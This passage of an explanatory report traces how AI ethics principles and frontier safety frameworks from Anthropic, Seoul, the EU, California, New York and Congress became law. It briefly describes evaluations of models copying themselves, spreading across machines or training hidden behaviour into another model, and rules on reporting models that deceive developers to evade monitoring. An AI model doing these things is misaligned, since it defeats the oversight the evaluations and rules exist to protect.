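Apart from any effect on laws, principles might have changed how companies behave. De Laat (2021), in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, looked for evidence of this at 24 companies that build their own AI. Nineteen had published principles, and the other five had accepted the Partnership on AI's tenets by joining it. He excluded Chinese companies and companies that publish mainly in languages other than English. He then searched the web for what each company had reported about regulation and about putting its principles into practice.

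Fourteen of the 24 had taken no concrete steps in their internal governance that he could find, and two more had only made their teams more diverse. The remaining eight had each set up an ethics committee or review board, and three of them (SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind) also had a panel of outside advisers. Half of the 24 had produced neither training materials nor software tools for responsible AI.

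Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of the rest. They had published free software that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently, shows which factors influenced a prediction, or protects the data used in training. Google employees had also proposed "model cards", short documents that describe a model's purpose and how well it works for different groups.

On this basis de Laat rejects the accusation that these three companies were just putting on a show. That seems right, since anybody can download the tools. But he had to rely on what companies chose to publish, and could not find out whether an ethics board had ever stopped or changed a product. Releasing a tool also does not guarantee that people will use it properly. In one experiment he cites, most data scientists misunderstood software meant to explain a model's predictions, and either trusted it too much or avoided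 it.

Ten of the companies had taken a public position on government regulation. Nine supported some form of it, usually for particular uses such as facial recognition. SAP, the German business software company, argued in 2018 that AI needed no new legislation. It later joined the EU's discussions about AI rules.

The American companies had changed their minds fairly recently. In January 2018, Microsoft still wanted more time to identify principles before anyone wrote new laws. About six months later, amid a bitter controversy over facial recognition, it called on the government to regulate that technology. In January 2020, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote that he had no doubt that AI needed regulation. De Laat attributes the shift mainly to public pressure.

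Microsoft also helped bring about a law, which general ethics principles had not done anywhere in the United States. In December 2018 it published a list of what a facial recognition law should contain, including independent testing, human review of important decisions and conspicuous notices. Washington State passed a law with similar requirements 15 months later, in March 2020. Microsoft succeeded through specific clauses and a well-placed sponsor. State Senator Joe Nguyen, who wrote the law, was also a Microsoft employee, and de Laat treats the episode as a probable case of regulatory capture.

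### An experiment with developers

A company that sincerely adopts ethics principles still depends on its programmers to follow them. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a code of ethics affects programmers' decisions. The ACM, a large professional association for computing, had just revised its code for the first time since 1992.

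Researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical dilemmas at work and asked what they would do. Telling some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

A sample of 168 people could miss a small effect, and answers to imaginary dilemmas may differ from what people do with a deadline approaching. The experiment also tested only the code of ethics, so a company that trains its staff repeatedly, or gives a review board power to stop a project, might get a different result. Still, the experiment suggests that companies can't rely on employees to absorb principles just because they are published.

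### The charge of ethics washing

Critics accuse companies and governments of ethics washing, which means talking about widely accepted principles such as fairness and transparency to avoid binding rules.

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, blames governments as well as companies, arguing that ethics is an easy option for officials who cannot or will not regulate. He describes a conference at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. When asked to explain why 1.6 million people's health data had been shared without a legal basis, she blamed the British government. Wagner also objects to the European Commission's plan to base voluntary guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why the Commission does not instead enforce those rights, which Europeans already have.

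Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, made the accusation as a member of the expert group. In an April 2019 article for *Der Tagesspiegel*, he wrote that he had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Members close to industry objected, and the published text lists only "critical concerns". He considered "trustworthy AI" a marketing story, but thought the guidelines were the best anyone had yet produced.

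Smuha replies that the group had to adopt the document by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Any member could have written a dissent, and none did. She adds that disagreements on the most controversial points often did not follow the divisions between industry, academia and civil society. But her first argument partly supports Metzinger, because a consensus rule that stops industry from dictating the text also lets it block a ban.

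Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019) that technology companies had funded and promoted academic work on AI ethics to prevent legal restrictions. In his account, companies welcome voluntary principles, tolerate moderate laws that require technical adjustments, and oppose laws that would limit or ban profitable uses.

The positions de Laat collected fit this prediction well. Microsoft and IBM both asked for regulation of facial recognition and opposed banning it. But they would have taken the same position if they sincerely believed, as IBM wrote, that blanket bans would sacrifice potentially life-saving benefits. Ochigame's theory would be easier to test on a law that costs a company money without forbidding anything.

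Wagner proposes six minimum criteria for distinguishing serious ethical commitments from those made for show. Here they are applied to the Asilomar principles.

| Wagner's criterion | How the Asilomar principles do |
|---|---|
| Early and regular participation by everyone with a stake | Partly met. Experts from several fields took part, but California's list of participants includes no consumer or workers' groups |
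| Independent outside oversight | Not met. Nobody checks whether signatories follow the principles |
| Openness about how and why decisions are made | Partly met. The organisers disclosed that they kept only principles with at least 90% support, but signatories need not explain their later decisions |
| A stable list of standards, with reasons for the choice | Partly met. The same 23 were in the resolutions of 2018 and 2023, but broad support among those present is a thin justification |
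| Ethics must not replace human rights | Partly met. Principle 11 refers to rights and dignity, but principle 13 only rules out curtailing liberty "unreasonably" |
| A clear account of how the commitments relate to the law, especially in a conflict | Not met |

The lack of oversight matters most in practice. Under principle 5, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but a laboratory that believes another is doing so has nobody to complain to. The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own work. In its pause letter of March 2023, it quoted principle 20, on managing advanced AI with proper care, and wrote that this was not happening.

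The test is a little harsh on a conference statement that was never meant as a compliance system. It suits the expert group's guidelines better, and they do better on it. More than 500 people commented on the draft. After some of them accused it of ethics washing, a small legal team reviewed the text, and the final version made obeying the law a separate condition of trustworthy AI. The criticism improved the guidelines, though they still lacked outside oversight.

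Smuha defends principles mainly as preparation for law. In June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines, the same group recommended that the EU consider mandatory traceability, audits and advance checks for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. The incoming president of the Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to propose legislation.

One of Metzinger's red lines also reappeared in Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans social scoring. The December 2018 draft of the guidelines already contained the sentence "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it does not apply to military AI. The European guidelines therefore look more like a slow first step towards regulation than a substitute for it. That defence is much less convincing for the California resolution, which the Assembly adopted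 again five years later without adding any duties.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google wrote its principles under pressure from its staff. Thousands of employees had protested when they found out that the company was helping the Pentagon use machine learning to analyse drone footage, under a programme called Project Maven. In June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Days later it promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

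The pledge influenced at least one expensive decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its whole list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. Many people would agree, especially after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The new principles still refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but an employee who objects to a weapons project can no longer cite a sentence that rules it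 out.

That July the US Defense Department awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI, and made similar awards to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The pledge had lasted more than six and a half years. Google could end it by editing a web page, whereas dropping the EU's ban on social scoring would require the European Commission to propose an amendment and both the Parliament and the member states to pass it.

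## How did companies' own safety policies become law?

In 2023 some AI developers began to adopt frontier safety frameworks, which commit them to having certain safeguards ready before they go further with a model that has dangerous capabilities. These commitments depend on what a model can do, whereas Google's weapons pledge ruled out a kind of product. California now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it, and New York will require the same from January 2027. Legislators in both states added fines and a duty to report serious incidents, but no requirement to stop work on a dangerous model.

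### One threshold, step by step

Anthropic published the first of these documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. It put its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no real risk of catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

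Anthropic listed five sample tasks for self-copying, including exploiting a flaw in a badly secured server, writing a program that spreads across undefended machines, and training a hidden behaviour into another language model. Each would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. The model would get ten tries at each task, with about $1,000 of computing per try, and would pass if it succeeded once. Passing half of the tasks would set off the warning, so with five tasks the model would have to pass at least three.

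Anthropic deliberately set this bar low, reasoning that a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten can probably be improved until it succeeds much more often. A model with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9^10). If it is equally good at all five tasks, it has roughly a 77% chance of passing three or more.

Anthropic promised to test its models every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even during training. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better training methods. The company tried to set its warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger begins at 600 units, the warning comes at 100, and a model that narrowly misses it at 99 will be tested again by 396, well before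 600. The margin depends on a correct guess about where the danger begins, and Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could yet put a firm upper limit on what a model can do.

If a model set off the warning, Anthropic could continue training it only if level 3 security was in place. This meant protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training until the security was ready or closer study had shown that the test was too cautious. If the model had already passed the danger point, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Before a level 3 model could be released, leading experts also had to spend dozens of hours on each subject trying, and failing, to get help from it that could lead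 to a catastrophe.

Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results itself. Its board could change the policy after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but had to publish any change before acting on it. Outside audits appear only in the company's early guesses about level 4. The promise to pause was still serious as written, because Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

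### From one company to sixteen

The idea came from outside Anthropic, which credited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals was developing a general framework for such policies and helped Anthropic design the self-copying tests. Governments also had some influence. Anthropic cited emerging proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States, and noted that many of its level 2 measures overlapped with promises it and other companies had made to the White House in July.

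British officials then promoted the approach under the name "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed their support in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. Wider adoption would have been good for safety if the policies worked, and for Anthropic, which would otherwise have been the only company obliged to pause. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

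Days later, on 21 May 2024, Britain and South Korea opened a summit in Seoul by announcing that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China among them. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, setting thresholds above which it would consider risks intolerable. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

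In eight months, one company's rule about pausing had become an international promise. However, each signatory chose its own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", so a company could set its threshold high enough that it would never have to stop. Companies faced no penalty for breaking the promise. The people whom the British government invited to comment included Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was advising xAI. Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the voluntary commitment, and Hendrycks said that it helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

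The summit seems to have spread the practice. When METR first compared company policies with the Seoul text, it found that three developers, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had detailed public commitments of this kind. By March 2025, METR (2025) had nine more policies to examine, and checked them for the components that the first three shared, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards on release, and conditions for halting deployment. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the weeks before the French summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered.

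### The fight over SB 1047

Meanwhile, in February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would have made much of this compulsory. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill's contents in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that succeeded it.

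Under SB 1047, developers would have needed a safety protocol before training began and the ability to shut a dangerous model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor. The same committee's *SB 1047* lists this requirement among the proposed amendments, with a start date of 2028. A new state board would have issued guidance and set standards for the audits. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

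The bill divided people who usually agreed. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it, and Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the bill would harm academic research and open-source AI because it could hold developers responsible for what other people did with their models.

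Anthropic took a middle position. It objected to letting the state enforce safety rules before any harm had happened, and asked instead for a law that would punish companies after a disaster if their precautions had been poor. After Wiener amended the bill in August, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although they had promised in Seoul that May not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not control. The bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models was close to that promise, but the bill also contained audits, large penalties and a state board with power to widen the law's scope. A company could oppose the bill and still intend to keep its promise, because it might not want a court to decide whether it had acted reasonably.

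Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could "give the public a false sense of security" by focusing on the largest models, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

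Newsom then asked a group of experts to work out what the state should do instead. Its three leaders included Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who had praised the Seoul commitments when they were announced. The group's June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and that they report serious incidents. As a warning, the group pointed to the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. The comparison explains the group's emphasis on disclosure, because if developers know the most about the dangers, the first task is to make them share that knowledge.

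### The European code

The European Union published its own version, a Code of Practice, in July 2025. The AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents, but it left the details to the Code. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting about a thousand companies, academics and campaigners, and Bengio chaired one of the working groups.

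Under the code's chapter on safety and security, each developer writes a framework with its own risk tiers, much as in Seoul, and sends it to the Commission's AI Office. The developer may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. It must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

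Companies may choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty, so it must demonstrate compliance another way. This is a fairly pure form of co-regulation, because the companies write their own frameworks and a public authority that can fine them reads those frameworks.

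### California settles for disclosure

Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It had passed the state Senate 37 to 0 before its final amendments. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature declared that the major developers had already made frontier frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some did not report enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. By the tests used earlier, this is strong evidence of influence, because the private documents came first, the law has the same structure, and the legislators acknowledged the companies' earlier work.

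The main duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, and risks from models they use only internally. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework.

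California thus made the companies' promises enforceable without deciding what they should promise. Suppose one company writes that it will stop training if its model passes three of the five self-copying tasks and the safeguards are not ready. It breaks the law if it then keeps training. If a rival writes only that its executives will weigh all the relevant considerations, it can train the same model without those safeguards and stay within the law, as long as the executives weighed them. The first company's specific promise therefore exposes it to a legal risk that its rival avoids.

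A company can also remove a promise if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports instead.

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties to assess risks and, when it releases a model, to report how far outside evaluators were involved. Contrary to some accounts, it does not require outside audits, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved.

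The state also added duties that the voluntary texts lacked or left vague. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. They may not punish employees who work on safety for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the law.

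The following table compares what each text requires when a developer finds a dangerous capability, and who can check or punish the developer.

| | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Pause training or delay release | Do not develop or deploy | Proceed only if the developer judges the risk acceptable | Follow whatever the company's own framework requires |
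| Who sets the threshold | Anthropic | Each company, with advice from governments | Each company, with the AI Office reviewing | Each company |
| Outside checks | Audits suggested for level 4 | Encouraged | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Disclosure of any that took place |
| Incident reports | Shared with other laboratories at level 3 | No fixed duty | To the authorities in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | To the state in 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
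| Whistleblowers | Anonymous internal reporting by level 3 | Not covered | No retaliation, as part of a healthy risk culture | Retaliation against safety staff is illegal |
| Maximum fine | None | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation |

Europe kept the duty to stop, though it left developers considerable room for judgement. California dropped that duty, along with mandatory outside audits, which its own legislators had proposed and no company had firmly promised.

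The incident rules are also narrower than they look. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a model deceives the developer to get around the developer's monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. California will therefore learn of many accidents only after they have injured someone, which is a weakness in a system meant to give early warning.

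### How large is the fine?

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million. The framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01%, while a European fine of 3% would cost the same company $300 million.

An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum fine of $10 million per violation and covered companies with annual revenues above $100 million, so a single violation could have cost the smallest of them about 10% of its annual revenue. Legislators then reduced the fine and raised the revenue threshold, which together cut that share to about 0.2%.

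The $1 million limit applies to each violation, so fines could add up, and a lawsuit by the attorney general would embarrass a company that sells itself as responsible. The fines may be enough to make companies file their paperwork, but $1 million is close to irrelevant for a developer deciding whether to hold back a profitable model. A penalty that small is hard to reconcile with the "severe consequences" that Newsom called for in his veto message.

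### New York and Congress

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York soon used it as one. New York's legislature had passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California's law existed. That version barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she complained the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed her concerns by aligning the act with SB 53.

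Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it has the same framework duty as California's law, in the same language. It does not include a ban on release. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A first violation will cost a company at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and any later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. The original maximums were the same as those SB 1047 would have produced for a model that used $100 million of computing power. State legislatures passed both sets of penalties, but governors prevented them from taking effect.

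New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules on reporting and publication. California gave no agency a comparable power, and its Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

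The same idea reached Congress in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). California's law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the draft's definition is almost word for word the same. The draft also shares too many figures with California's law for coincidence to be plausible: 50 deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in damage, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

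Obernolte and Trahan's draft is stricter than SB 53 in two ways. Licensed private auditors would check whether developers obeyed the law and whether their frameworks were adequate. Nobody judges the frameworks' adequacy under California's law. The draft also defines critical safety incidents to include theft of model weights, loss of control and the failure of a safeguard, even if nobody is hurt. In return, it would override state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

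On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the broader draft. Depending on their size, developers would have to produce risk-management frameworks, submit to independent audits and report incidents, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). If the bill passed, Anthropic's 2023 idea would become federal law, with the outside checks that California removed but without the pause.

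### A different order in China

In China, binding rules came before the industry's main safety commitments. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to follow rules on content and training data. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an association with close ties to the industry ministry. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about risks, and support safety research. Much of this resembles the Western texts, but the companies did not promise, as Zhipu had in Seoul, to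 define capability thresholds or to withhold a model whose risks they could not reduce.

A body close to the government drew up these commitments for companies that the government already regulated. They are better understood as a way for officials to extend their policy to subjects on which they have not yet written rules, such as the risks of very capable models, than as a purely private initiative that might later become law. A Chinese company also has less reason than an American one to hope that a voluntary promise will help it avoid a law.

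### Did companies show what was possible, or set the limit?

On one view, voluntary practice made the American laws possible. A legislature that wanted to regulate frontier models in 2022 would have had to invent the thresholds, tests and safeguards itself. By 2025 a dozen companies had written safety frameworks, so they could hardly argue that publishing one was impossible. SB 53 lets a developer meet its reporting duties with the "system card" that many companies already publish alongside a new model. But legislators went beyond company practice in places. They counted more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as a catastrophe, whereas Anthropic had been thinking of thousands of deaths.

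Critics can reply that companies shaped the law's content and also limited how much it could require. The Assembly committee's analysis supports them, listing provisions that legislators weakened or removed "to address opposition concerns". Besides cutting the fine, legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, protection for contractors who report dangers, and public disclosure of risk assessments for models used only inside the company. Nearly all of these would have required more than the leading developers were already doing.

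Newsom's own decisions suggest the same thing. His main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest models. Yet he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for even richer companies. By then he had the report from his experts that he had wanted before legislating. But the problem of small, dangerous models was no closer to being solved, and the two bills differed most in how much they required of developers.

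Not all companies tried to limit SB 53, though. Anthropic supported it. Two industry associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it outright. Two technology trade groups and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee's list does not show which of them asked for which change.

Europe is the best evidence that companies' voluntary practices do not by themselves limit what the law can require. Several of the companies that had fought SB 1047 signed a European code that required outside evaluation, barred them from proceeding when risks were unacceptable, and was backed by much larger fines. The AI Act was already law, so they could decide only how to comply with it. In California, where the governor had just vetoed a bill, they could still hope for no law at all. The frameworks gave legislators on both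 continents a starting point, but the companies' bargaining position seems to have determined how much of them became compulsory.

The audits in the FRONTIER Act will test this explanation. Developers want one national law instead of differing state laws, so Congress has a bargaining tool that California's legislature never had.

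## Do companies keep the promises they make to governments?

Until audits like those in the FRONTIER Act become law, outsiders mostly have to judge American AI companies by what the companies publish about themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) took this approach with 16 companies and found public evidence for an average of 53% of what they had promised. The rest probably includes both broken promises and work that companies didn't disclose.

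### Eight promises to the White House

Seven companies made the promises on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16, according to Reuters' *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*. This table lists the promises in plain words, with the average scores Wang and colleagues calculated.

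| Promise | Yes-or-no indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers ("red-teaming"), including help with weapons and hacking | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
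| Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks | 4 | 92% |
| Publish reports on new models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Give priority to research on harm to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI to work on major problems such as cancer and climate change | 3 | 35% |

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Biden administration officials called these promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations have followed, so the promises still apply under their original terms. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI but took no action on the companies' promises.

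On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

In July, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. A company that never built such a model would have had nothing to test or report. In September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one, so the promises could apply to every developer.

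### How a company earned its score

Wang and colleagues took 30 phrases from the text and turned each into a yes-or-no question. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports so that each company controlled its own score. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the rest.

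OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four points (13%), although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The promise to protect model weights shows how the scoring worked. It has three indicators: security controls for the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and a rule limiting access to staff who need the weights. Anthropic earned the first point by describing measures such as controls that require two people, and the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access without specifying that they restricted access to weights, so it scored 67%. Google earned only the third point and scored 33%.

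Cohere received no point for restricting access to its model weights, although it had stated that it limited access to cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools to authorised employees who needed them. The researchers decided that restricting access to infrastructure was not the same as restricting access to weights. A more generous scorer might have given Cohere the point, because a company has to store its weights on infrastructure.

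This was the worst result for any of the eight promises. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which gets zero in one calculation and full marks in the other because it does not develop frontier models. Of the other 15 companies, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

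### Is a low score a broken promise?

Only one of the eight headings, on public reports, included a promise to publish information. If a company kept its promises under the other seven without disclosing it, Wang and colleagues would still score it as failing. Secrecy about how companies protect model weights is reasonable, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weights, so the researchers argue that the others could disclose more without putting their models at risk.

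Some of the scoring was also stricter than the promises. Companies promised to set up rewards for people who report flaws in AI systems, *or* to include AI systems in the "bug bounty" programmes they already had for ordinary software. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each did one and scored 50%, although they had apparently done what they promised. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did both. If either is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise, and the average score rises from 34% to 50%.

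Elsewhere the scoring was generous. Companies whose main models did not produce sound or images got all four points for watermarking. Cohere earned four of its 13 points this way, and without those questions its score would fall from 43% to 35%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers point out that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

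The scores do not measure whether the promises changed what companies did. The researchers used a search tool to find what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before any of them signed. OpenAI earned both points for rewarding people who report flaws, through a programme it had opened in April 2023. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would surely have done anyway to attract customers.

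The promises most plausibly had a real effect on information-sharing with the government. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that did not exist when they made their promises, access to new models before and after release. No other company earned the point for information-sharing. But both companies might have had other reasons to cooperate, such as wanting a good relationship with a possible regulator. Comparing them with developers that never signed, such as Mistral and xAI, would better test whether signing mattered.

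### Why did members of the Frontier Model Forum do best?

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, took the top six places. They averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may do a little to help companies keep their promises, because the Forum publishes technical advice partly for that purpose.

Part of the members' lead comes from the scoring, however. Wang and colleagues generally accepted membership as evidence that a company shared information with others and belonged to a forum that shares information on risks. Those two criteria are worth almost 7 percentage points. If members received no credit for them, their lead would fall from about 34 points to about 27, which is still large.

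Early signing explains the results about as well as Forum membership does. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. But all six Forum members signed in July, so it is nearly impossible to separate the two explanations. Inflection, the only other company that signed in July, scored 37%. Its score is weak evidence that membership matters more than signing early, because in March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff, which left few people to keep its promises.

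Company size does not explain much of the difference in scores either. Apple and Nvidia, which are among the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic, which was far smaller, scored 80%.

The most likely explanation is that the promises suited some businesses better than others. The White House wrote them for companies that build the most powerful models, which were also the most likely to sign first and to qualify for the Forum. These companies already had red teams and published long technical reports. Palantir and Scale AI sell services that depend largely on other companies' models, so they had much less to report. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the early signatories' existing practices better matched the promises.

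### Late and missing reports

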